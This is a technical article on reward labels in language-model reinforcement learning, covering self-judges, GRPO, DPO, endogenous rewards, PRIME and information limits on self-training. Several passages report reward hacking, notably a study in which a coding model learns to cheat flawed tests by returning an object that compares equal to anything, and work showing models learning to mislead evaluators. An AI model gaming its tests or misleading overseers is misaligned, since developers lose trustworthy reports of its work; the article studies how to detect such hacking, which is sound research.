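# Non-distillable reward signals: training a policy on labels it cannot produce for itself

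## What it means for a policy to reproduce its reward label

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by scoring what it does. A language model repeatedly receives a prompt, writes a response and gets a score for it, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour) to make responses similar to the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually do this after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. Because the procedure optimizes only the score, it can raise the score while the quality of the answers stays flat or falls, which researchers call reward hacking. The risk of reward hacking depends a good deal on where the score comes from, and especially on whether the model could have worked it out alone.

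### The parts of a training run

The model under training is the *policy*. In older work on games and robots, a policy was the rule that picked an action in each situation. For a language model, the action is a whole response, so the policy assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights. The policy usually trains on responses it wrote itself, so the only new information in training comes from the scores.

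The *reward label* is the score for one response. It is often 1 (accept) or 0 (reject), but in programming tasks it may be a fraction, such as the share of tests that a program passes. One label usually covers the entire response, so a long solution with a serious error in the middle that happens to end with the right answer gets the same 1 as a solution with no errors.

When no program can determine the label, a *judge* supplies it, either a person or a language model instructed to grade. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, calls a judge "reference-free" if it sees the question and the response but no correct answer, and argues that such a judge can assess only whether an answer looks right. A judge that is the policy itself or a copy of it is a self-judge. Self-judging is inexpensive, but when Zhou tested it, judge approval rose through training while accuracy stayed flat.

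A *reference answer* is a known correct answer that the policy does not see. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero with such answers. The model had to put its final answer to a maths problem in a set format, and a fixed rule compared it with the reference answer. For programming contests, a compiler ran the model's code against prepared test cases. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats such training with verifiable rewards as very close to training on human preferences, except that the learned scoring model becomes optional. Guo and colleagues used no learned scoring models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies hack them in large-scale runs. The later DeepSeek-R1 also had to write and converse, and for those tasks they did use learned scoring models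 of preferences. They limited these to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the second reinforcement learning stage because they had found that more steps could lead to hacking.

*Group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, is the algorithm behind both models. For each question it samples a group of $G$ responses (16 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero), obtains a label $r_i$ for each, and measures every label against its own group:

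$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The result is the response's advantage. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. A cap limits how much any single update can gain from shifting a response's probability, and a penalty discourages drifting far from an earlier version of the model. Suppose 4 of 16 responses earn a 1 and the others a 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each response labeled 1 gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each labeled 0 gets about −0.58. If all 16 labels agree, every label equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. *NGRPO* (2025) discusses this case.

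*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, works from pairs. A judge compares two responses to the same prompt and picks one, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on the picks directly, without fitting a separate scoring model and without a reinforcement learning loop. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss to minimise is

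$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1; $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before training; and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss ties the policy to that copy. Each update makes $y_w$ more likely and $y_l$ less likely, and the update is larger for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues had human preferences in mind, but the loss doesn't depend on who chose the preferred answer. In Zhou's runs the policy accepted or rejected its own answers, and DPO then trained it to favour the accepted ones.

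### The word "non-distillable"

"Non-distillable reward" is one possible name for a label that the policy cannot produce for itself, but it is not a standard term. Researchers study the subject under other names, including reference-free judging, intrinsic reward, hidden rubrics and outside grounding.

The related term *distillability* usually means how well a small student model can be trained to imitate a larger teacher, a process called distillation. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes teachers to make them easier or harder to copy. Its "undistillable" teachers kept their own performance while the students that imitated them collapsed, which the paper offers as a way for developers to protect a model as intellectual property. With reward labels, the judge takes the teacher's role and the policy takes the student's, but a copy of the judge is an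 unintended by-product of training the policy on its scores.

One result from Zhan and colleagues still applies here. They gave teachers from the Qwen3 family pairs of student solutions to the same question, one ending in a correct answer and one in a wrong answer, and compared how well each solution fitted the teacher's own probabilities. On superGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions, the wrong solution fitted better for about 60 to 66% of the prompts. A policy that faithfully reproduces a scorer's labels also reproduces the scorer's mistakes.

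### A working definition

What follows is a working definition, put together for the present purpose and not taken from the literature. Write the label as

$$R = g(x, y, Z)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $g$ the scoring rule, and $Z$ the outside information: anything the label depends on that the policy does not have when it answers. $Z$ might be a hidden reference answer, the result of running a program, or an event that has not happened yet. For a self-judge $Z$ is empty, since $g$ is just the policy's own weights under a grading prompt.

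A natural measure of what the policy is missing is the entropy of $R$ given $x$, $y$ and the weights $\theta$. Entropy is the average surprise in an outcome, in bits: 0 for a certainty, 1 for a fair coin. Suppose the prompt asks about tomorrow's weather and the policy answers that rain has a probability of 70%. Now grade that forecast in two ways. Ask the same policy whether the forecast is a good one, always taking its most probable verdict, and the label is a fixed function of text and weights, so 0 bits remain unknown. Or wait a day and score the forecast against the sky. If the 70% is an honest and accurate figure, the policy still lacks

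$$-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 0.3\log_2 0.3 \approx 0.88 \text{ bits}$$

No amount of thinking will shrink that figure. Only more evidence about the weather would.

Ordinary entropy is a flawed measure here, though, because it ignores the computation needed to reach an answer. For example, the question of how many primes lie below ten million fully determines its answer (664,579). In the ordinary sense, then, a hidden answer key adds no information to the prompt, and the entropy of an exact-match label is zero. Yet a policy that cannot do the count remains uncertain about the answer.

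Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, repair this by fixing in advance what the observer can compute. Their own example is a stack of intercepted messages in cipher, which in Shannon's theory reveal the enemy's plans completely and in practice reveal nothing. They choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors and define the uncertainty as the smallest average surprise that any member of the family can reach. Applied to reward labels:

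$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(R \mid x, y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x,y](R)\right]$$

The *usable information* in the prompt and response is how much they reduce the uncertainty about $R$ from $H_{\mathcal{V}}(R)$, the uncertainty with no input. Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of predictors that the policy could run on its own internal states, so the definition depends on the policy's weights.

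Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging the family never raises the uncertainty, so a label that one policy cannot predict may be predictable to a bigger one, or to the same one after more training. Processing can also make a label easier to predict. Decrypting the messages adds a great deal of usable information but no Shannon information; *Data Checklist* (2024) describes such a step as making existing information more usable without creating any. A long chain of reasoning before the verdict, or access to a calculator, has roughly the same effect on a maths question. Whether a label is reproducible therefore depends on both the label and the policy at that point in training.

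### Why unpredictability is the wrong test

It would be convenient to stop there and recommend labels with high $H_{\mathcal{V}}$. Four examples show why that fails.

In the self-judge example, the policy can fully predict the label, and the label gives it no outside information. Any wrong answer the policy would endorse scores as well as a right one, so training can't favor the right one. The label is both predictable and useless in this case, which is probably why unpredictability seems like the solution.

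A coin flip is a counterexample to that idea. It leaves a full bit unknown, more than the weather did, but it bears no relation to the response. Every response therefore has the same expected advantage, and the updates are noise. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They took a coding model that had learned to cheat its tests and continued training it with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. On a fixed set of cheating programs, they measured how often the model, when asked, could assess the program, predict that the tests would accept it and explain the trick. The random rewards didn't teach cheating, and over about 70 steps that share fell from 0.74 back towards 0.15, the level of an honest model.

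Noise can also make a self-judge's label look like one the policy cannot produce for itself. If the self-judge's verdict is flipped at random 30% of the time, the policy has 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the label, the same as in the rain example. But a response that the self-judge rates good still earns 0.7 on average, and one that it rates bad earns 0.3, so over many samples training moves the policy in the same direction as it would without the noise, only more slowly.

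An unpredictability test errs in the opposite direction on an exact-match check when the policy can solve the question. For example, the check might compare the policy's response to 17 × 24 with 408. A competent policy can forecast this label almost perfectly, so $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is near zero and the test would reject the check along with the self-judge. But the policy makes its forecast by doing the multiplication, and it could never correctly forecast a 1 for a wrong answer. At worst, the samples are wasted because all 16 responses in the group are right, which makes their advantages zero and gives GRPO no reward signal to train on.

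The last case is a human judge with a blind spot. Suppose a reviewer grades research summaries and never opens the citations. Her grades depend on what is in her head, which the policy cannot access, so by the definition above the label draws on outside information. The policy can still exploit the label if it has a few thousand of her grades, because summaries with invented citations score as well as summaries with real ones and are easier to write. Blind spots can also be subtler. Among the work that Zhou cites, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that both people and preference models sometimes prefer a convincingly written answer to a correct one, and Wen and colleagues (2025) found that training on human feedback can teach a model to mislead its human evaluators.

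The aim is a label that the policy can predict only by being right. More precisely, for any response the policy can find, by whatever route, a confident and accurate forecast that $R = 1$ should go together with the response being correct. The condition has to cover every such response because training is a search over responses, and a scoring rule that works on typical answers may fail on the unusual ones that the search finds. The exact-match check meets the condition if its answer key is right. Tomorrow's weather also meets it, probabilistically, since the policy can improve its expected score only by forecasting better. The self-judge and the careless reviewer don't meet it. The coin flip meets it only trivially, because the policy can never confidently forecast a 1.

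### Testing whether a label is reproducible

A developer can test this by collecting prompts that the policy has not trained on and sampling several responses to each. The developer records the label that training would assign to each response and, separately, whether the response is correct. The correctness check uses a source that does not involve the judge, such as Zhou's "hidden anchor", an exact-match check outside the training loop. The developer then runs each prompt and response through the policy, saves its activations (the internal numbers it computes), and fits a simple model, called a probe, to predict the label from them. A cruder test is to ask the policy to predict the label.

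The usual score for such a probe is the AUROC, which here is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen accepted answer above a randomly chosen rejected one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) defines the AUROC the same way for probes of correctness, but with correct and incorrect answers. It scores every answer with a probe that was not trained on that answer's question, so the probe cannot score well by memorising questions.

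A high AUROC over all the answers together settles very little, since an honest label and a hackable one can both produce it. The step that separates them is to compute the score again within the right answers and within the wrong ones. Among the wrong answers the task is to tell those that the judge will accept from those that it will reject. A probe that manages this cannot be relying on correctness, because none of these answers is correct. The four example labels should come out as follows:

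| Label | Probe on all answers | Probe on wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Self-judge | High | High |
| Coin flip | Chance | Chance |
| Exact-match check | High where the policy can tell right from wrong | Nothing to find: the check accepts none of them |
| Human judge with a blind spot | Often high | Above chance once the policy has picked up the blind spot |

Reproducing the label among correct responses is less alarming, because it means the policy can predict which of them a judge will mark down, perhaps for style or length.

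The difference between whether an answer is correct and whether the model believes it is correct matters in practice, as Lu (2026) found in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, which tested four open models of up to 14 billion parameters. Lu sampled eight answers per question in mathematics and film trivia, kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and then asked each model whether it believed its own answer. Truth and self-verdict usually agree, so a probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones might be reading either. To tell them apart, Lu compared right answers that the model rejected with wrong answers that it endorsed. The standard correctness probes usually ranked the endorsed wrong answers higher. A control probe fitted only on correctness labels did the same in all eight comparisons where it was trained on one subject and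 tested on the other. The activations came from the end of the answer, before the model had seen any request to judge it.

Lu's conflict cases show how a pooled score can mislead, but not how common such conflicts are, because they are a selected subset in which the model gave a confident verdict. They also bear on the first row of the table. In every model, the direction in activation space that tracked the self-verdict carried over between mathematics and films, so a self-judge's label can be read at least partly from the policy before anyone asks for it.

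A probe can also succeed by picking up on features that are visible without looking inside the model. For example, long answers and answers the model writes with low confidence are wrong more often. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* identifies question difficulty as another such feature. With difficulty in the baseline, hidden states from early in the reasoning added little across questions, though they could still separate two answers to the same question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) requires a probe to beat a classifier that sees only features of the prompt, such as its length, keywords and subject, and counts only the margin above that classifier as evidence of something internal. Tests on reward labels should therefore compare answers to the same question where possible and report the margin. How much the baseline matters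 depends on the purpose, however. If the judge simply rewards length, then length alone predicts the label, even among wrong answers, and the label is still reproducible.

The closest published work to the full test is by Beigi and colleagues. They trained coding models on contest problems with a reward from an incomplete test suite that three known tricks could exploit. One trick was to return an object that evaluates as equal to anything the test compares it with. A complete suite, not used in training, checked whether each program really worked. Their fixed diagnostic set included programs that pass the flawed tests but fail the complete ones, which are the accepted wrong answers that the split calls for. In their main run, the model's ability to predict what the flawed tests would accept crossed the study's threshold at about step 47, while sustained cheating began only at about step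 164. A probe could detect that ability from the activations with an AUROC of 0.90 on held-out examples and 0.86 on types of trick left out of its training data.

The model's stated reasons shifted as well. At step 40, the reason given for the cheating programs was that they were correct solutions in 82% of cases. By step 200 that share had fallen to 14%, and in 74% of cases the stated reasons included that the output was wrong. By then the model's forecast of the label no longer matched its belief about correctness. Because the tests ran outside the model, on real code, this experiment is a mechanical counterpart of the careless reviewer. $Z$ was not empty, but the policy still learned to predict $g$ on wrong answers.

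The probe's targets were the model's own written assessments, as graded by two other language models, rather than the reward itself, so this isn't quite the label-prediction test. The AUROC of 0.90 measures how well the probe recovered the model's opinion about the tests. It doesn't measure how often that opinion was accurate, although the later cheating suggests that it was accurate often enough. A proper label-prediction test would use the actual reward labels.

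A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest loss that any predictor in the family can reach, so a single trained predictor gives only an upper bound on it. Xu and colleagues show that the estimate approaches the true value as samples accumulate, with an error that typically shrinks like one over the square root of their number, but this guarantee holds only for the chosen family. A linear probe that finds nothing is therefore evidence only about linear probes, and a policy trained for thousands of steps of reinforcement learning can search far more capably. A developer also has to repeat the test as training goes on, because a test at step 20 of the coding run would have come before the ability it was looking for. Good behaviour between tests does not show that the policy lacks the ability. When Beigi and colleagues switched a cheating model to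 the complete test suite, its cheating rate fell from 0.40 to 0.06 within 20 steps, but its ability to describe and predict the exploits hardly changed. After 80 steps they restored the flawed tests, and sustained cheating returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

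## Why a fixed scoring function ends up in the policy's weights

The coding model that went back to cheating within 22 steps had retained much of its information about the flawed tests. Other scoring rules also leave traces in the weights. For one common training objective, a short derivation shows that the policy's probabilities end up containing the whole rule. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on this result.

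### The optimum under a KL penalty

The objective is to earn high scores without moving far from the reference policy. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. For a prompt $x$, training seeks

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

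where $\beta$ is the price of moving away. Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into one. Dividing it by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right]$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not sum to 1 over all responses. Call its sum $N(x)$ and divide by it:

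$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log N(x)$. Since $N(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, the best policy is $\pi^*$.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the reference policy gives each of them 50% of the time, the rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ is about 7.39 for the first answer and 1 for the second, so the optimal policy gives them about 88% and 12% of the time. Always giving the first answer would raise the expected reward from 0.88 to 1, but it would also raise the penalty from 0.16 to 0.35, so the reward minus the penalty would fall from 0.72 to 0.65.

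### Reading the reward back

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two policies:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log N(x)$$

In the example, the first term is 0.28 for the first answer and −0.72 for the second. These differ by 1, as the original rewards do. The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it never affects a comparison between answers.

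Rafailov and colleagues prove that this works for every reward function, provided the reference policy gives every response some probability. Each reward function corresponds to exactly one policy, and two reward functions share a policy only if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. They conclude that DPO loses no generality by doing without a separate scoring model.

A reward score that depends only on the prompt and the response cannot be strictly non-distillable, because it can in principle be recovered from the trained policy's weights. This holds whether the score comes from a learned scoring model, a language model with a fixed grading prompt, or a rule about length. Keeping the judge secret doesn't help, because the recovery uses only the policy and its reference model.

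Recovering the score, however, requires the weights of both the trained policy and the starting checkpoint. The trained policy alone gives only the sum of $\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $r/\beta$, so a response may have high probability because training rewarded it or because it was already likely before training. A developer who saved the starting checkpoint can separate the two terms. The probing test addresses the separate question of whether the policy can also predict its label when asked. Recovery does no harm when the score is a sound exact-match check, because the recovered function is then correctness.

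### What happens to outside information

When the label is $g(x,y,Z)$, the policy has to choose its response without knowing $Z$. As long as the policy can't influence $Z$, it can only maximise the average label,

$$\bar r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\left[g(x,y,Z) \mid x,y\right]$$

and the derivation goes through with $\bar r$ in place of $r$. The weights absorb the average given the prompt and response, and only the variation around that average stays out.

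In another version of the weather example, the policy answers "rain" or "no rain" and earns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. If the chance of rain is 70%, the average labels for the two answers are 0.7 and 0.3. Starting from 50/50 with $\beta$ at 0.2, the optimal policy again gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%. With the right $\beta$, we can recover the 0.4 difference between the average labels from these probabilities, but not whether it rained on a particular day.

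The noisy self-judge from the earlier example has the same two averages, so it has the same optimum. In both cases, the policy therefore learns nothing from the part of the label that stays out of the weights. Whether a label is useful depends on what its average tracks, which is the weather for the forecast and the policy's own opinion for the self-judge.

With a hidden answer key, the question may fully determine the label, so the average label for that question is the label itself. The policy's weights can come to contain it either because the policy learned to solve the problem or because it memorised the key.

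### Limits of the identity

The derivation assumes that the policy can assign any probability to any response. In practice, a network shares its weights across all prompts, and training stops before it reaches the optimum.

The policy also learns directly only from responses it samples. A response with a reference probability of one in a million turns up about once in 62,500 groups of 16. The formula assigns it a definite probability at the optimum, but if the run never samples it, the policy can reflect its score only by generalising from similar responses, and may do so poorly. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites two analyses in which rewards read from probability ratios generalised worse to unfamiliar data than rewards from models with a separate scoring output, and could rely heavily on superficial cues in individual tokens (the words and word fragments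 that a model writes one at a time).

The unknown constant matters when comparing prompts. Rewards of 5 and 4 produce the same policy as rewards of 1 and 0, so the ratio doesn't show whether a prompt's answers were all good or all bad.

Without the KL penalty, the identity fails. The expected reward is then a weighted average of the individual scores, which is maximised by putting all the weight on the highest one. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the choice of a single token. Rewards of 1 and 0 and rewards of 1 and 0.9 both lead to a policy that always gives the first answer, so the policy shows which answer scored higher but not by how much. Very small penalties are nearly as bad. At $\beta = 0.001$, the value used in the paper's experiments, a reward difference of 1 corresponds to a probability ratio of $e^{1000}$. No training run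 reaches that ratio, and the ratio in an actual checkpoint probably depends as much on when training stopped as on the reward. GRPO makes the scores even harder to recover because it rescales the labels within each group. The updates still push probability towards whatever scores well, but there is no clean formula for recovering the scores from the policy.

### Rewards read from a model's own probabilities

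If a trained policy contains a reward function, an ordinary language model might contain one too, before any reinforcement learning. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that it does. They treat the training text as the work of an expert who maximises some unknown reward while otherwise writing as randomly as possible. Inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and they show that ordinary next-token prediction already solves a version of it. The model's raw output scores, or logits, play the part of a function that values each possible next token by the reward expected from there on. For a whole response, the implied reward is

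$$\hat r(x,y) = \alpha \log \hat\pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the language model, $\alpha$ sets the scale and $V(x)$ depends only on the prompt. They call this the *endogenous reward*. It has the same form as the earlier identity, with a flat reference policy that treats every string alike. A self-judge that scores an answer by the probability of the word "Yes" after a grading question is a special case.

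Li and colleagues prove that if a model's log-probabilities are close to the expert's, its preferences between two responses are close to those of the true reward. They don't claim to recover the true reward itself, because many reward functions would explain the same expert. The argument's weak point is its reliance on the expert. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a model should know about but should not assert half the time. A model that has learned the even split assigns about the same endogenous reward to the misconception and the correct statement.

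The experimental results are still respectable. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a scorer can pick the better of two responses, the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 70.2% accuracy. Prompting the same model to grade gave at most 64.6%, and the best of four purpose-trained reward models reached 70.1%. Accuracy was highest on safety (91.2%) and chat (84.7%) and lower on mathematics (56.7%) and code (53.2%). On the benchmark's hard pairs it was 49.4%, roughly chance.

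Li and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the endogenous reward of a frozen copy of itself. Its average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8, with the largest gain on Minerva (12.1 to 22.8) and the smallest on AIME 2024 (19.0 to 20.4). In their theory, such gains come from fewer compounding errors. The bound on the shortfall from the expert grows with the square of the response length under imitation, but only linearly after reinforcement learning. In the example they describe, the model drifted into nonsense and Python code partway through its response before this training, and gave a clear solution afterwards. Some of the gain may therefore come from responses staying coherent to the end.

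The KL optimum shows what else this training does. With the endogenous reward in place of $r$ and the model itself as the reference, it becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \hat\pi(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

The trained policy is the old policy with its probabilities raised to a power and renormalized. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2, and two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% move to 69% and 31%. With $\alpha$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.01, the KL coefficient in Li and colleagues' run, the exponent is 101 and almost all the probability goes to the first answer. This effect, called sharpening, shifts probability towards answers that were already probable and adds no new knowledge. It helps when the most probable answer is right but makes errors more frequent when that answer is wrong. Li and colleagues warn that a model might reward itself for false statements that fit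 its learned patterns, and they suggest occasional correction from people or rules. They also argue that repeating the procedure gains nothing, because the new policy is already optimal for the reward that one would extract from it.

### Trivial text and its correction

The most probable answer is often right in mathematics but often a cliché in creative writing. When Wang and colleagues trained writing models using their own log-probabilities as the reward, the output became more predictable and less varied, which they call *triviality bias*. The reward barely distinguished good prose from ordinary prose. Across 10,000 outputs, sentences that a panel of three language models had picked out as excellent scored slightly lower on average than ordinary ones (−1.11 against −1.08).

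Their correction, TCER, uses two frozen models: a generalist $\pi_b$, and a specialist $\pi_s$ made by fine-tuning the generalist on high-quality writing. The reward for each token is

$$\log \pi_s + k\,(1-\pi_s)^{\lambda} \log \frac{\pi_s}{\pi_b}$$

with $k = 3$ and $\lambda = 2$. The log-ratio is large for tokens that the fine-tuning made more likely, and the factor in front of it switches the bonus off for tokens that were nearly certain anyway. A token with a probability of 0.95 under the specialist and 0.90 under the generalist scores −0.05 with or without the correction. One that went from 0.05 to 0.30 scores −1.20 without it and +1.43 with it. A token at 0.30 under both models gets no bonus, so rarity alone earns nothing.

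Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half of a set of 20,000 writing samples and used the other half for reinforcement learning. Two of their nine writing scores show the pattern:

| Training | LongBench-Write | WritingBench, literature and arts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 54.0 |
| Fine-tuning only | 83.1 | 63.1 |
| Plus plain endogenous reward | 84.5 | 64.6 |
| Plus TCER | 86.3 | 67.8 |
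| TCER without the factor $(1-\pi_s)^{\lambda}$ | 81.5 | 62.7 |
| TCER without the $\log \pi_s$ term | 76.2 | 60.1 |

Fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement, and the log-ratio by itself does worse than no reinforcement learning. Language models also graded the writing, so these are gains in those models' approval. The mathematics results are firmer because those benchmarks have answer keys. A Qwen2.5 mathematics model scored 19.1 before fine-tuning, 44.1 after it, 48.9 with the plain reward and 50.2 with TCER.

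The paper describes the method as free of external supervision, but it is free only of external judges. The log-ratio measures what the model learned from text someone had selected as good, and each training group also included a completion from the dataset. Outside information enters the reward once, through the fine-tuning data, and the reward then stays fixed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an endogenous reward has an inherent ceiling.

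### Refreshing an implicit reward with outcome labels

Implicit rewards can also help assign credit to the steps of a long solution. *Process reward models* score each step, but labeling steps by hand to train them is expensive. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains one without step labels, and finds that adding step labels in a second stage brings no consistent improvement.

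*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025) brought this idea into reinforcement learning with a method called PRIME. It uses a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, and defines the reward of a response as $\beta \log(\pi_\phi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. PRIME chooses this formula rather than deriving it from an optimum, so the formula doesn't depend on a KL penalty, and PRIME trains its policy without one. The log-probability of a response is a sum over tokens, so the reward splits into a score for each token.

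The policy and the reward model start as copies of the same fine-tuned model. In each round, the policy generates four responses to each of 256 prompts, and a fixed rule grades them against reference answers or test cases. After dropping prompts that were too easy or too hard, PRIME trains the reward model to predict the grades, combines its token scores with the grades to compute advantages, and updates the policy. PRIME retrains the reward model each round because a policy optimised against a static one eventually finds its errors. If the policy starts producing a kind of wrong answer that the reward model scores highly, the rule grades those answers as wrong in the next batch, and the reward model is trained on those grades.

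After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0 on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9 for training on the grades alone and 28.8 for the starting model. Training on the grades alone took 2.5 times as many steps to reach the same training reward. Cui and colleagues report that updating the reward model during training was key to these gains, and that initializing it as a copy of the starting model worked better than training it beforehand on extra responses.

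The token scores are less reliable than the total, though. Training constrains only their sum, and Gao and colleagues point out that many ways of dividing the credit give the same sum. If a solution's total is 2, all of it might be assigned to the decisive step, or to a formatting habit that happens to accompany right answers. Their alternative is to train the model to predict, at every point in a solution, whether the final answer will be right, and to score each step by how much it changes the prediction. On ProcessBench, a test of locating errors in reasoning, a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained this way had an F1 score (which combines missed errors and false alarms) of 39.1, compared with 25.4 when trained with the kind of implicit reward PRIME uses.

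Under this scheme, the value of a half-finished solution is its chance of success, which depends on the policy that will finish it. As the policy improves, old predictions go out of date even if they were accurate when made, which is a second reason to keep retraining. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the log-ratio to an agent's actions and uses the previous version of the policy as the reference, so the baseline changes during training. Retraining still depends on the quality of the grades, so a gap in a test suite would carry over to the step scores in every round.

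## What a self-generated reward can and cannot teach

The grades that keep PRIME's reward model accurate come from answer keys and test suites. With a self-generated reward, the policy instead labels its own answers, using its verdicts on them, the agreement among its samples or its confidence. Several groups have reported better answers after this kind of training, while others have seen the training collapse. Information theory sets a limit on what the policy can learn this way, but the limit is looser than one might expect.

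### The information bound

Let $T$ be the target, such as the correct answers to a fixed set of questions. The *mutual information* $I(T;\theta)$ is the number of bits by which knowing the weights $\theta$ reduces uncertainty about $T$. In a round of self-training, a policy with weights $\theta_0$ samples responses using random numbers independent of $T$, computes labels from those responses and $\theta_0$, and updates its weights to $\theta_1$. Anyone who already knew $\theta_0$ would therefore learn nothing more about $T$ from seeing $\theta_1$.

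In this situation the *data-processing inequality* applies. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, describe it as a conservation constraint: processing cannot create information about an external variable beyond what the inputs contain. Here it gives

$$I(T;\theta_1) \le I(T;\theta_0)$$

The proof splits the information in both sets of weights in two ways:

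$$I(T;\theta_0,\theta_1) = I(T;\theta_0) + I(T;\theta_1 \mid \theta_0) = I(T;\theta_1) + I(T;\theta_0 \mid \theta_1)$$

The term $I(T;\theta_1 \mid \theta_0)$ is zero because $\theta_1$ adds no information about $T$ once $\theta_0$ is known, and the last term can't be negative. The same argument applies to every later round, so no number of rounds can raise the information above its starting value. Freezing the judge as a copy of $\theta_0$ doesn't help, since the copy contains no information that $\theta_0$ lacked.

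An answer key breaks the chain because the label then depends on $T$ directly. Each 0-or-1 label can add at most one bit, or 0.81 bits if the key accepts a quarter of the responses. This is very little per response, but a long run collects many labels. The questions and any documents the policy reads while judging may also carry information about $T$, so the bound has to include them as outside sources.

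The bound also limits accuracy. Suppose that a policy faces many yes/no questions, and that all the information in its weights justifies 60% confidence in one answer to each. If it samples its answers in those proportions, it is right $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time. If it always gives the more probable answer, it is right 60% of the time. Training on its own preferences can raise its accuracy by those eight percentage points, but no further.

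### Latent ability and the generation–verification gap

The inequality concerns Shannon information. By that measure, a hidden answer key adds nothing to a question about counting primes, because the question already determines the answer. A policy can therefore have all the information it needs to answer a question and still answer it badly. Zenil and colleagues concede that conservation only sets an upper limit, and that different representations and search procedures make different parts of the information within that limit accessible to a finite learner.

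Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, try to measure the accessible part. For a learner with a fixed budget of parameters and computation, they look for the model $P$ of the data $X$ that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The first term, *epiplexity*, is the length of the model and is used as a proxy for the structure that the learner can absorb. The second term is what still looks random to that learner. Very easy data score low on both. Data far too hard for the learner score low on the first and high on the second, even if a stronger learner would find structure in them.

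The extreme example is a one-way permutation, a scrambling function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. For an observer with unlimited computation, the input and output determine each other, so neither adds information to the other. An observer with limited computation can predict the output from the input but not the input from the output. A model could in principle scramble numbers of its own choosing and practise unscrambling them, since it would already know the answers. With a true one-way function this practice would be useless, because reversing the function would remain beyond any capacity the learner could have. Self-training therefore needs problems with a smaller gap in difficulty between generating them and solving them.

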